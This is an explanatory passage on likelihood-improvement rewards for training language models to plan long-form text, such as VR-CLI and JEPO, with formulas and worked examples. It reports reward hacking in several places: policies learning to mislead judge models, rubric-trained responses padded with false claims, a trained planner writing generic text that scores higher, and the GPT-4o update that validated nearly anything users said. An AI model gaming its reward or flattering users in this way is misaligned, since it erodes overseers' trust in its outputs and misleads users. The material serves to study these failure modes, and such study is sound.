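# Rewarding Long-Form Text by Likelihood Improvement: How the Proxy Works and How It Fails

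## The problem of rewarding long text, and the measures used

A likelihood-improvement reward is a training signal for language models that write long text. The model first writes a plan or reasoning, and its reward depends on how much this raises the probability of an existing human-written text. Researchers developed such rewards for tasks where good examples exist but nobody can write a program that recognises a good attempt.

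Writing the next chapter of a novel is one such task. Suppose a model has a summary of a published novel up to a certain chapter, notes on the main characters and a short synopsis of what happens next. A program cannot grade the model's chapter by comparing it with the published one, because a good chapter could differ from the original in almost every sentence. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained models on this task with a reward based on the published chapter. They call that chapter the gold completion; "reference completion" is a more neutral name for any existing text used in this way. They explicitly assume that a plan that makes the published chapter easier to predict should also help a model write a better one.

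### Why a program cannot grade a chapter

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores for its own output. The model in training, the policy, receives a prompt and samples a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). A scoring procedure turns the response into a number, the reward, and the training algorithm shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Many models now reason before they answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, write this set-up as a policy $\pi_\theta$ that takes a prompt $p$, produces a reasoning trace $z$ and then an answer $a$. Training maximises the expected reward:

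$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{z,a \sim \pi_\theta}\,[R(z,a)]$$

Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the model it started as.

What the model learns then depends on $R$. In mathematics, $R$ can be a few lines of code that compare the final answer with the known one, and in programming it can be a suite of tests. Models sometimes exploit the tests, but it is hard to pass checks of this kind without solving the problem. There is no comparable check for a chapter. A generated chapter will never exactly match the published text, and Gurung and Lapata point out that the "correctness" of a story is ill-defined. Paying people to label continuations is also expensive, because any story can continue in so many ways.

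### Proxy rewards and how they fail

Any score for a chapter is therefore a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the quality people want. A proxy leaves things out, but according to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a single number can still rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. The problem arises when training pairs an imperfect score with an optimiser strong enough to find the score's mistakes, because an error that was rare in the starting model's output can then become common.

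The result is usually called reward hacking, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses the term only for behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the "true reward", the hypothetical function that designers would be happy to optimise. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, uses a wider definition, in which a policy hacks its reward when it gains by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. The wider definition suits long text better because it is hard to show that a story's quality has fallen.

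Over-optimisation is continued training that keeps raising the proxy after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. In *Lecture 9* of his 2026 course on post-training, Nathan Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model scores well on its training examples but badly on fresh ones. An over-optimised model scores well on fresh examples too, so testing it on held-out examples with the same score won't reveal the problem. His example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI shipped on April 25, 2025 and withdrew three days later. Training had included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model came to validate nearly anything a user told it. Offline benchmark results had looked good and test users had preferred the new version; only some expert testers had said that it "felt off".

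Drift is the gradual movement of a model's behaviour away from what its designers intended, and it need not involve any single exploit. For example, a policy is drifting if its prose grows a little more predictable with every hundred training steps, even if no one chapter looks like an exploit.

### Preference models, judges and rubrics

The oldest source of $R$ for open-ended text is a learned preference model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. The standard form works poorly on stories. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 pairs of story continuations with verdicts from professional screenwriters. The best conventional preference model, which outputs a single score, agreed with the screenwriters on 54.1% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, acting as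 judges, reached 60.0% and 62.0%. The paper's own model, trained to write an analysis before choosing, reached 68.3%. Some of the remaining gap may be disagreement among readers, which is common with fiction. An imperfect reward can still be useful. A story model trained with the paper's model as its reward beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1% of human comparisons and lost in 25.4%.

Long responses are also harder to judge. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than twenty reward models on responses averaging about 3,000 tokens. For most questions, a model had to rank one good response above three worse ones. The best overall score was 74.9 out of 100, and the best on writing tasks was 83.1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the preferences counted as correct for those tasks, so the scores measure agreement with other models more than with readers. The team also planted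 errors at different depths in texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-4o found fewer of them as the texts grew longer, and did worst on errors in the middle. A conventional scoring model was less affected by length but mostly caught errors near the end. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A language model can also act as judge without any special training, but such judges tend to favour machine prose. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, gave people and a judge model the same 200 short stories, half by humans and half by language models, without saying who wrote which. On a five-point scale, people rated the creativity of the human stories 3.16 and of the machine stories 3.27, a difference well within chance. The judge gave every machine story a 5. The bias can be far larger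 on long scholarly text. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but an automated judge rated the human drafts at 310 and GPT-5.2 at 2490 for overall usefulness, on the Elo scale used in chess.

Training against a judge makes its weaknesses matter more. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a strong model as a "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. When the small judge gave its score without reasoning first, the policy's training reward kept rising while its gold-standard score fell. Policies trained against small judges that reasoned first scored very well with the gold-standard judge too, but they had learned to write responses that misled it.

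Rubrics break the judgement into a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model (the verifier) marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained policies this way on medical and science questions and checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak verifier, the training reward climbed while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the criteria that the weak verifier newly marked as met from one checkpoint to the next, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. With a strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

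A better verifier did not fix the flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong verifier, a panel of models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when grading by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when grading without it. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalised errors or padding. Over training, the responses grew longer and made more false claims. The evidence is correlational, and the panel consists of models rather than doctors, but the pattern is what one would expect from a rubric that mostly rewards adding content.

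### Likelihood and perplexity

Likelihood rewards need no judge, only an existing text and a language model that can assign it a probability. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes such a reward as measuring support for one continuation without assuming that it is the only valid story.

A language model reads some context and gives every possible next token a probability. The likelihood of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Take the four-token sentence "She locked the door", and suppose that after some context a model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.25. The likelihood is

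$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.01$$

This product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A 2,000-token chapter with the same geometric mean probability per token would have a likelihood of about $10^{-1000}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. Practitioners therefore add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. The natural logs of the four probabilities are −0.693, −2.303, −0.223 and −1.386. Their sum, −4.605, is the log-probability of the sentence, and the average per token is −1.151.

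Perplexity turns that average back into a more readable number. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a page of software documentation, defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood. For a text $y$ of $T$ tokens after context $x$:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here the perplexity is $e^{1.151} \approx 3.16$, so on average the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. If a plan added to the context mentions that the woman shuts herself in, the probability of "locked" might rise to 0.4 and that of "door" to 0.5. The likelihood of the same sentence would then rise to 0.08, and its perplexity would drop to 1.88.

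A language model can score a text this way without generating anything. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, can take in a whole text at once and output a distribution over the next token at every position. To score a published chapter, one feeds in the context followed by the chapter and reads off the probability of each token in the chapter. The context tokens affect these predictions, but their own probabilities are left out of the sum. Scoring a 2,000-token chapter takes a single pass, whereas generating one normally takes about 2,000 successive steps. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a reward based on this score needs only the policy's reasoning and the reference completion, so the policy does not have to write an answer.

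Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured with the same tokenization and the same amount of visible context. Models that split text into different tokens average over different units. More context can also lower a model's perplexity on the same text. In Hugging Face's worked example, GPT-2 gets a perplexity of 19.44 when it reads a test corpus in separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, the most it can take in at once. When the blocks overlap by half, most tokens have more text before them, and the perplexity falls to 16.44.

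### Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO

If the real chapter is available, the obvious approach is to train on it directly with supervised fine-tuning. This adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of reference completions given their prompts, with no reasoning trace, sampling or reward. Gurung and Lapata tried this with 1,004 chapters from 22 books. The resulting model repeated itself, and only 23.7% of the words in its chapters were distinct, against 32.7% for the untrained model. They estimated from 20 comparisons by people who work in creative writing that a reader would prefer the fine-tuned model's chapter to the untrained model's only 15% of the time. The training set was tiny, and they suspect that much more data would help, so the result is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. But it explains why they wanted to train the planning instead of the prose.

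For that they used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, computes a reward $r_i$ for each, and compares every output with its own group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the output's advantage. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose four plans earn rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.354, which gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the differences, so a trivial gap in reward can affect training as much as a large one.

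If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that the group then contributes nothing to the update, however bad its outputs were. This problem is common with judges that grade each response separately. Huang and colleagues found that they frequently give several responses the same score. On writing tasks, where a tie counted as a failure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 71.9 when it picked the best of four responses and 40.9 when it graded them one by one.

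The full objective adds a limit on the size of each update and the KL penalty:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of output $i$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 in a single update. The model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence itself is an average of log-probability differences over the policy's own outputs:

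$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

In practice, one samples a text from the policy and scores it under both the policy and the frozen copy of the starting model. If the text has probability 0.08 under the policy and 0.01 under the frozen copy, it contributes $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. The penalty discourages outputs that are very unlikely under the starting model, whether they are better or worse.

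Developers disagree about whether the penalty is worth using. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, lists several 2026 agent-training recipes that omit it, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. In his own team's experiments, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, and the team left it out of the final recipe. He also observes that rewards checked by a program are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so the penalty is less necessary with them. That reasoning does not apply to long text, where the reward is a proxy. Yet Liu and colleagues, whose reward came from judge models, also left the penalty out because it had not improved their results.

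## How the likelihood-improvement reward is computed and trained

Gurung and Lapata call their method Verifiable Rewards via Completion Likelihood Improvement (VR-CLI). The name echoes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. In VR-CLI, the verifiable part is only a calculation of how much better a language model predicts a published chapter after reading a given plan.

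In each round of training, the policy reads notes on a novel and writes some reasoning that ends in a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures the perplexity of the published chapter with and without the plan in its context, so no model writes a chapter during training. The percentage fall in perplexity determines the reward, which GRPO uses to update the policy.

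### Next-chapter prediction

Gurung and Lapata built the method around a task they call next-chapter prediction, which uses two models. A reasoning model writes a plan from the available information about the story, and a story generator writes the chapter from that information and the plan. Both start as the same model, but training changes only the reasoning model. In most experiments, the starting model is the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model that can read very long inputs.

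The data come from 30 popular or acclaimed novels published in 2024 or later, each between 67,000 and 214,000 tokens long. Recent books are less likely to have been in a model's original training data, in which case memorization could lower perplexity. Overlap is still possible because the Qwen models also came out in 2024, but Gurung and Lapata report little evidence of contamination. They excluded sequels and retellings of older stories so that each book would contain everything needed to follow it.

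The researchers used 22 of the books for training, four for validation and four for testing. Since they split the data by book, no test chapter comes from a novel the policy trained on. They also dropped the first two and last two chapters of each book, along with chapters shorter than 200 words or longer than 5,000. This left 1,004 chapters for training, 162 for validation and 181 for testing. Because the novels are under copyright, the researchers released their code but not the dataset or the trained models.

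For each chapter, the policy receives the first five texts in this table. Only the scoring model receives the sixth, the reference completion.

| Text | Content | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Story sketch | Outline of the whole book, including later chapters | 787 |
| Earlier summary | Summary of the chapters so far | 676 |
| Character sheets | Notes on the three main characters, drawn from the chapters so far | 2,073 |
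| Previous chapter | Full published text | 2,466 |
| Synopsis | Short summary of the real next chapter | 154 |
| Next chapter | Full published text | 2,499 |

The synopsis comes from SuperSummary, a website with chapter-by-chapter summaries of books. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, condenses the site's summaries of all the chapters into the sketch and those of the earlier chapters into the running summary. It also writes the character sheets from the novel's text and filters out claims that the text does not support.

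The policy therefore starts planning with an outline of how the book ends and a synopsis of the chapter it is supposed to predict. Gurung and Lapata modelled this on how they expect a novelist to work, with a rough outline of the book and a short note on what each chapter should do. The policy has to add detail to that note. For chapter 15 of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." In the novel, Carl expects to hear a member of staff "through the wires" and instead hears Peter Van Laar himself, a man he has spoken to perhaps twice. A good plan might anticipate the social distance between the two men, which the synopsis leaves out.

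### Measuring the improvement

The follow-up paper *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025) includes the prompt given to the policy. The prompt specifies reasoning in pairs, each consisting of a citation from the story information and a conclusion drawn from it. The response must end with a detailed paragraph that begins "In summary:". This paragraph is the plan. It is typically about 100 tokens long and follows several hundred words of reasoning.

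Only the plan goes to the scoring model, so the reasoning before it can raise the reward only by leading to a better plan. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of the output, so it reinforces the reasoning along with the plan, including any parts that contributed nothing.

Let $x$ be the story information, $y$ the published next chapter and $a$ the plan. The improvement $I$ is the percentage by which the plan lowers the chapter's perplexity:

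$$I(x,y,a) = 100 \times \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

The value is positive if the chapter became easier to predict and negative if it became harder. Because the formula uses a ratio, a fall in perplexity from 20 to 19.6 counts the same as a fall from 10 to 9.8. Both are improvements of 2%, so a chapter in unusual prose does not earn less simply because its perplexity starts high.

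The ratio also has a simple meaning in terms of log-probability. If the plan raises the average log-probability per token by $\Delta$, the perplexity shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\Delta}$, and

$$I = 100 \times (1 - e^{-\Delta}) \approx 100\,\Delta$$

when $\Delta$ is small. An improvement of 1% is thus a gain of about 0.01 in the average log-probability of a token.

The frozen model that scores the plans also writes the chapters later, so the reward measures whether a plan helps the model that will use it. GRPO already needs this model in memory to compute the KL penalty, so using the same copy for both jobs takes little extra memory. The perplexity without a plan does not depend on the policy, so it can be computed once for each chapter before training starts, as Gurung and Lapata point out. After that, scoring a plan takes one pass over roughly 9,000 tokens of story information, plan and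 chapter.

### From improvement to reward

The improvement could serve as the reward directly, with negative values raised to zero if necessary. For next-chapter prediction, Gurung and Lapata converted it into four steps instead:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } I < 0.05 \\ 0.5 & \text{if } 0.05 \le I < 1 \\ 0.9 & \text{if } 1 \le I < 2 \\ 1 & \text{if } I \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

Gurung and Lapata did this because large improvements are rare early in training. If only large gains were rewarded, nearly every early plan would get zero and the policy would have little to learn from. Instead, a plan gets half the maximum reward for an improvement of just 0.05%, and the higher steps preserve some incentive to look for bigger gains. They found that this mild shaping helped keep training runs consistent.

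In preliminary tests, the untrained model's plans produced an average improvement of −0.06%, meaning they made the published chapters very slightly harder to predict. Gurung and Lapata do not explain the figure, but the comparison is demanding because the scoring model is given the synopsis and the rest of the story information with or without the plan. A plan that merely restates the synopsis therefore adds almost nothing, and one that guesses wrongly about a scene makes the author's actual words less likely. If a typical early plan does a little of both, the average improvement should be near zero.

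The steps discard some information in return. Improvements of 1.1% and 1.9% earn the same reward, as do improvements of 2% and 6%. If every plan for a chapter earns the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group, even when some plans are clearly better than others. But the reward stops rising at a 2% improvement, so training doesn't push the policy to keep lowering a chapter's perplexity once its plans reliably reach that threshold.

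### A worked example

Suppose that the frozen model gives a published chapter a perplexity of 20.0 without a plan, and that the policy writes four plans. With these plans in context, the perplexity becomes 19.7, 19.5, 19.995 and 19.9. The improvement from the first plan is

$$100 \times \left(1 - \frac{19.7}{20.0}\right) = 1.5\%$$

which earns a reward of 0.9. The other rewards follow in the same way. The last column shows what the advantages would be if the reward were the raw improvement.

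| Plan | Perplexity with plan | Improvement | Reward | GRPO advantage | Advantage from raw improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19.7 | 1.5% | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| B | 19.5 | 2.5% | 1 | 1.02 | 1.44 |
| C | 19.995 | 0.025% | 0 | −1.52 | −1.16 |
| D | 19.9 | 0.5% | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.66 |

The mean reward is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.16, 0.36 and 0.01, which average 0.155, so the standard deviation is 0.394. Plan A's advantage is $(0.9 - 0.6)/0.394 = 0.76$.

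This calculation divides the sum of squares by the group size, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does in its statement of GRPO. Some software divides by one less than the group size, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate. Using the smaller divisor in the example would shrink the advantages to 0.66, 0.88, −1.32 and −0.22. With 16 plans per group, the difference is about 3%.

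If the reward were the raw improvement, plan B would score far higher than the rest, and training would mostly push the policy towards plans like it. The steps bring the rewards for A and B close together, so the policy learns from both. Plan D, which helped a little, gets only a mild push downwards. Plan C gets the strongest push of all, also downwards, although it lowered the perplexity slightly. At a perplexity of 19.99 instead of 19.995, it would have reached the first threshold and earned 0.5.

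These percentages look tiny because perplexity reflects an average over tokens. A 2% fall in perplexity raises the average log-probability by $-\ln 0.98 \approx 0.0202$ per token. Over a chapter of 3,000 tokens, which is close to the average in the test set, the total gain is

$$3000 \times (-\ln 0.98) \approx 60.6$$

or about 61 nats, the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural. The plan has made the exact text of the chapter about $2 \times 10^{26}$ times as probable. Even so, it accounts for very little of the chapter. At a perplexity of 20, the chapter's log-probability is about −8,987, and 61 nats is 0.7% of that.

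By the same arithmetic, the first threshold, a 0.05% improvement, is only 1.5 nats over 3,000 tokens. A plan could reach it by raising the probability of a single word from 0.1 to 0.45, if the probabilities of the other words in the chapter stayed the same. Early in training, one word in the published text can therefore determine whether the reward is 0 or 0.5.

### Training settings

Gurung and Lapata sampled 16 outputs per prompt, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. They kept the version of the policy with the best average improvement on the validation books. Systematic searches over settings were too expensive, so they based their advice on trial runs.

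Larger groups helped, even after they accounted for the extra computation. They attribute this to the higher chance that a larger group contains at least one plan with a reward above zero. For instance, if one early plan in 20 clears the first threshold, a group of four has a 19% chance of containing a success, and a group of 16 has a 56% chance. They also found it worthwhile to adjust the prompt until the untrained model earned rewards more often.

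A rare success has a strong effect on the update. According to *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, comparing outputs within a group keeps the training signal reliable even when rewards are sparse. But if one plan out of 16 earns a reward and the other 15 earn nothing, the rewarded plan's advantage is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$, whether it earned 0.5 for barely clearing the first threshold or 1 for clearing the last.

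The reward settled early at a low value until Gurung and Lapata raised the limit on output length to 2,048 tokens, even though most of the reasoning traces were shorter than 1,024. The plan comes at the end of the output, so a trace that reaches the limit loses some or all of the plan. They suspect that the tighter limit had been cutting off promising reasoning and giving it a poor reward.

They set the KL penalty coefficient to $10^{-6}$, which is 50,000 times smaller than the default of 0.05 in some software libraries. The low value gave better results, and they suggest that it let the policy explore and that the reward was robust enough to need little constraint. But they also found heavy repetition in some of the reasoning traces, and they list a larger penalty as one possible remedy. A higher average improvement on the validation books would not show whether the traces had degraded in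 this way.

Training raised the average likelihood improvement on the test books. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.68% to 1.68% in science fiction, from 0.50% to 1.11% in fantasy, from 0.27% to 0.91% in romance and from −0.33% to 0.60% in historical fiction. These averages come from four novels, so the differences between genres may be due to the individual books. A 3-billion-parameter model also improved in every genre, but after training its plans still made the published chapters slightly harder to predict in every genre except science fiction.

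### The key assumption and an example plan

The reward is useful only if plans that help the frozen model predict the published chapter also help it write a better one, which is Gurung and Lapata's key assumption. The model scores a published chapter by predicting each token given the author's preceding words, but when it writes a chapter, it has only the words it has produced so far. A plan that helps with prediction may therefore help less with writing. A small human evaluation gave the assumption some support.

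Two plans in the paper's appendix show why the reward needs testing. Both are for the tenth chapter of Grady Hendrix's *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, in which girls at a home for unwed mothers cast a spell to transfer one girl's constant vomiting to their doctor. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote a sensible plan. The girls gather an egg, a lemon and other ingredients, and the egg turns black as they recite the spell. They hide a bag in the doctor's office and later hear him being sick. This plan improved the perplexity of the published chapter by 1.50%, which corresponds to a reward of 0.9.

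The trained model's plan achieved 2.58% and would earn the full reward of 1, but it is much worse to read. It mentions the spell briefly, then jumps ahead to a woman's reunion with her daughter, which probably comes from the sketch of the whole book. Nine of its eleven sentences begin with "The chapter ends with", and several include the phrase "a sense of closure". Most of it seems of little use to a writer. Gurung and Lapata do not explain why it scored higher. The trained model's reasoning was also more derivative in general. On average, 29.8% of its three-word sequences did not appear in the story information, compared with 60.7% before training.

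One pair of plans could be an accident, but Gurung and colleagues met the same problem when they used VR-CLI again in the follow-up. The policy's reasoning became repetitive, and it learned to give generic writing advice instead of specific proposals for the chapter. They responded by changing the reward:

$$R_{\text{contrastive}} = I(x, y, a) - 0.5 \times I(x, y', a)$$

Here $y'$ is a random chapter from a different book. The second term measures how much the plan helps to predict that unrelated chapter, and half of this improvement is subtracted from the reward. For example, a vague plan that improves the right chapter by 1.5% and the unrelated one by 1% gets a reward of 1.0, while a specific plan that improves only the right chapter by 1.5% gets 1.5. All plans in a group are scored with the same random chapter so that the comparison between them is fair.

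With this change, the ratio of distinct words to total words in the plans rose from 0.046 to 0.136. In an example from *The God of the Woods*, the policy trained on the original reward repeatedly described how the chapter ends and how eager the reader will be to continue. The policy trained on the contrastive reward planned an interrogation in a holding cell, where an officer tells Louise that John Paul has accused her and she answers sarcastically.

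## What the reward optimises, and which model does the scoring

In Gurung and Lapata's example, the plan with the higher reward was worse to read. The reward's objective helps explain how this can happen. Its usual formulation treats the reasoning trace as a hidden variable, meaning something that shaped the data but that nobody recorded. Novels are published without the author's planning notes, so the training data contain the prompt and the chapter but not the thinking that connects them.

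Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ a reasoning trace and $y$ the reference completion. Assume for now that one model, the policy $\pi_\theta$, writes the trace and also predicts the text after it. The probability that it produces the reference completion is then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The sum covers every possible trace, and each term is the probability of writing that trace multiplied by the probability of producing the reference completion after it. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a three-sentence story about a cat who is hungry in the first sentence and sleepy in the last. In the hidden middle sentence, she eats a mouse.

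### JEPO's lower bound

Ideally, training would raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ directly. But nobody can add up all possible traces, and a handful of samples gives a biased estimate of the gradient of the logarithm. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, therefore optimise a lower bound instead. They call the method JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), after Jensen's inequality. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs:

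$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\right] = \mathcal{L}(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is easy to estimate. One samples some traces, measures the log-probability of the reference completion after each, and takes the mean.

Suppose the policy writes only two traces, each half of the time, and the reference completion has a probability of 0.4 after trace A and 0.1 after trace B. Its overall probability is 0.25, which has a logarithm of −1.386. The average of the two log-probabilities is −1.609, so the bound is 0.223 below the true value.

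This shortfall has an exact meaning. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the policy had written trace $z$, given that it went on to produce the reference completion, is

$$p(z \mid x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

This is the posterior over traces. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p(z \mid x,y)$$

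Averaging both sides over traces from the policy turns the left side into the shortfall and the right side into a KL divergence:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \mathcal{L}(x,y) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x,y)\big)$$

In the example, the posterior gives trace A a probability of 0.8 and trace B 0.2. The divergence from the policy's even split to this distribution is again 0.223. If every trace made the reference completion equally likely, the divergence would be zero, so the bound is also exact for a policy whose traces make no difference to that likelihood.

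The textbook way to narrow the gap is to train another model that sees the reference completion and proposes traces likely to lead to it. Tang and colleagues avoid that expense by averaging the probabilities of $n$ sampled traces before taking the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(n)}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(y \mid x,z_i)\right]$$

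With $n = 1$, this is the original bound. With $n = 2$, the example gives −1.498, and larger values of $n$ bring it closer to −1.386. Tang and colleagues compared the two versions on competition mathematics, using four traces per update for both. The multi-sample version did noticeably better, and on held-out problems it roughly matched ordinary reinforcement learning that uses a program to check answers.

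The multi-sample version also changes how much credit each trace gets. In JEPO, a trace's raw advantage is the log of the group's average likelihood minus the same quantity computed without that trace. Suppose four plans give a chapter log-probabilities of −8,960, −8,970, −8,980 and −8,990. The best plan makes the chapter about 22,000 times as probable as the second-best does, so it accounts for nearly all of the average. Its raw advantage is 9.7, while each of the others gets −0.29. For long texts, the multi-sample bound therefore rewards almost only the best trace.

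### What counts as the best trace

If the model's predictions after each trace stay fixed, the single-sample bound is highest when the policy always writes the trace with the largest $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)$, meaning the trace after which the model gives the reference completion the highest probability. That trace does not have to be true, readable or recognisable as reasoning. For a single known chapter, a trace that contained the chapter would be hard to beat.

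The policy cannot do that, because it has to write a trace before it knows which of many possible chapters will follow. This can favour caution. As an invented example, if a bold plan is right one time in ten, and it improves perplexity by 1% when right and worsens it by 0.5% when wrong, then on average it worsens perplexity by 0.35%. A vague plan that always improves perplexity by 0.1% is better. VR-CLI's stepped reward also favours the vague plan, which gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0.09 for the bold one. This may be one reason why the policy in Gurung and Lapata's follow-up work learned to give generic writing advice.

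Hu and colleagues instead rewarded a trace by the probability of the reference completion after it, multiplied by the probability of the trace itself under the original model. An improbable trace therefore gets a lower reward even if it helps prediction. They also trained the model to sample traces in proportion to this reward instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. The ideal model would sample from the posterior, so with the traces above it would write A 80% of the time and B 20%. They argue that this preserves a variety of useful traces, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning settles on a few.

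A KL penalty can have a similar effect. If the predictions again stay fixed, the policy that maximises $\mathcal{L}$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model has the form

$$\pi^*(z \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\;\pi(y \mid x,z)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a posterior in which the starting model supplies the prior probability of each trace. Tang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, which puts the exponent near 1,000, so the formula gives very little weight to a trace's plausibility under the starting model. The formula does not describe their training exactly, because they also rescale the advantages.

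### The two terms of the gradient

The policy can raise the bound by writing helpful traces more often or by getting better at predicting the reference completion after the traces it already writes. The gradient has one term for each:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{reinforcing useful traces}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x,z)}_{\text{fitting the reference text}}\Big]$$

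The reinforcing term is ordinary reinforcement learning with the log-probability of the reference completion as the reward. In practice, implementations subtract the average of the other traces' rewards from each trace's reward, which reduces noise without biasing the gradient. The fitting term is supervised fine-tuning with a sampled trace in the context. Without a trace, only this term would remain, and the method would be plain supervised fine-tuning.

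Now let a frozen model $q$ do the scoring, as in VR-CLI. The bound becomes $\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}[\log q(y \mid x,z)]$. Since $q$ does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient of $\log q$ is zero and the fitting term disappears:

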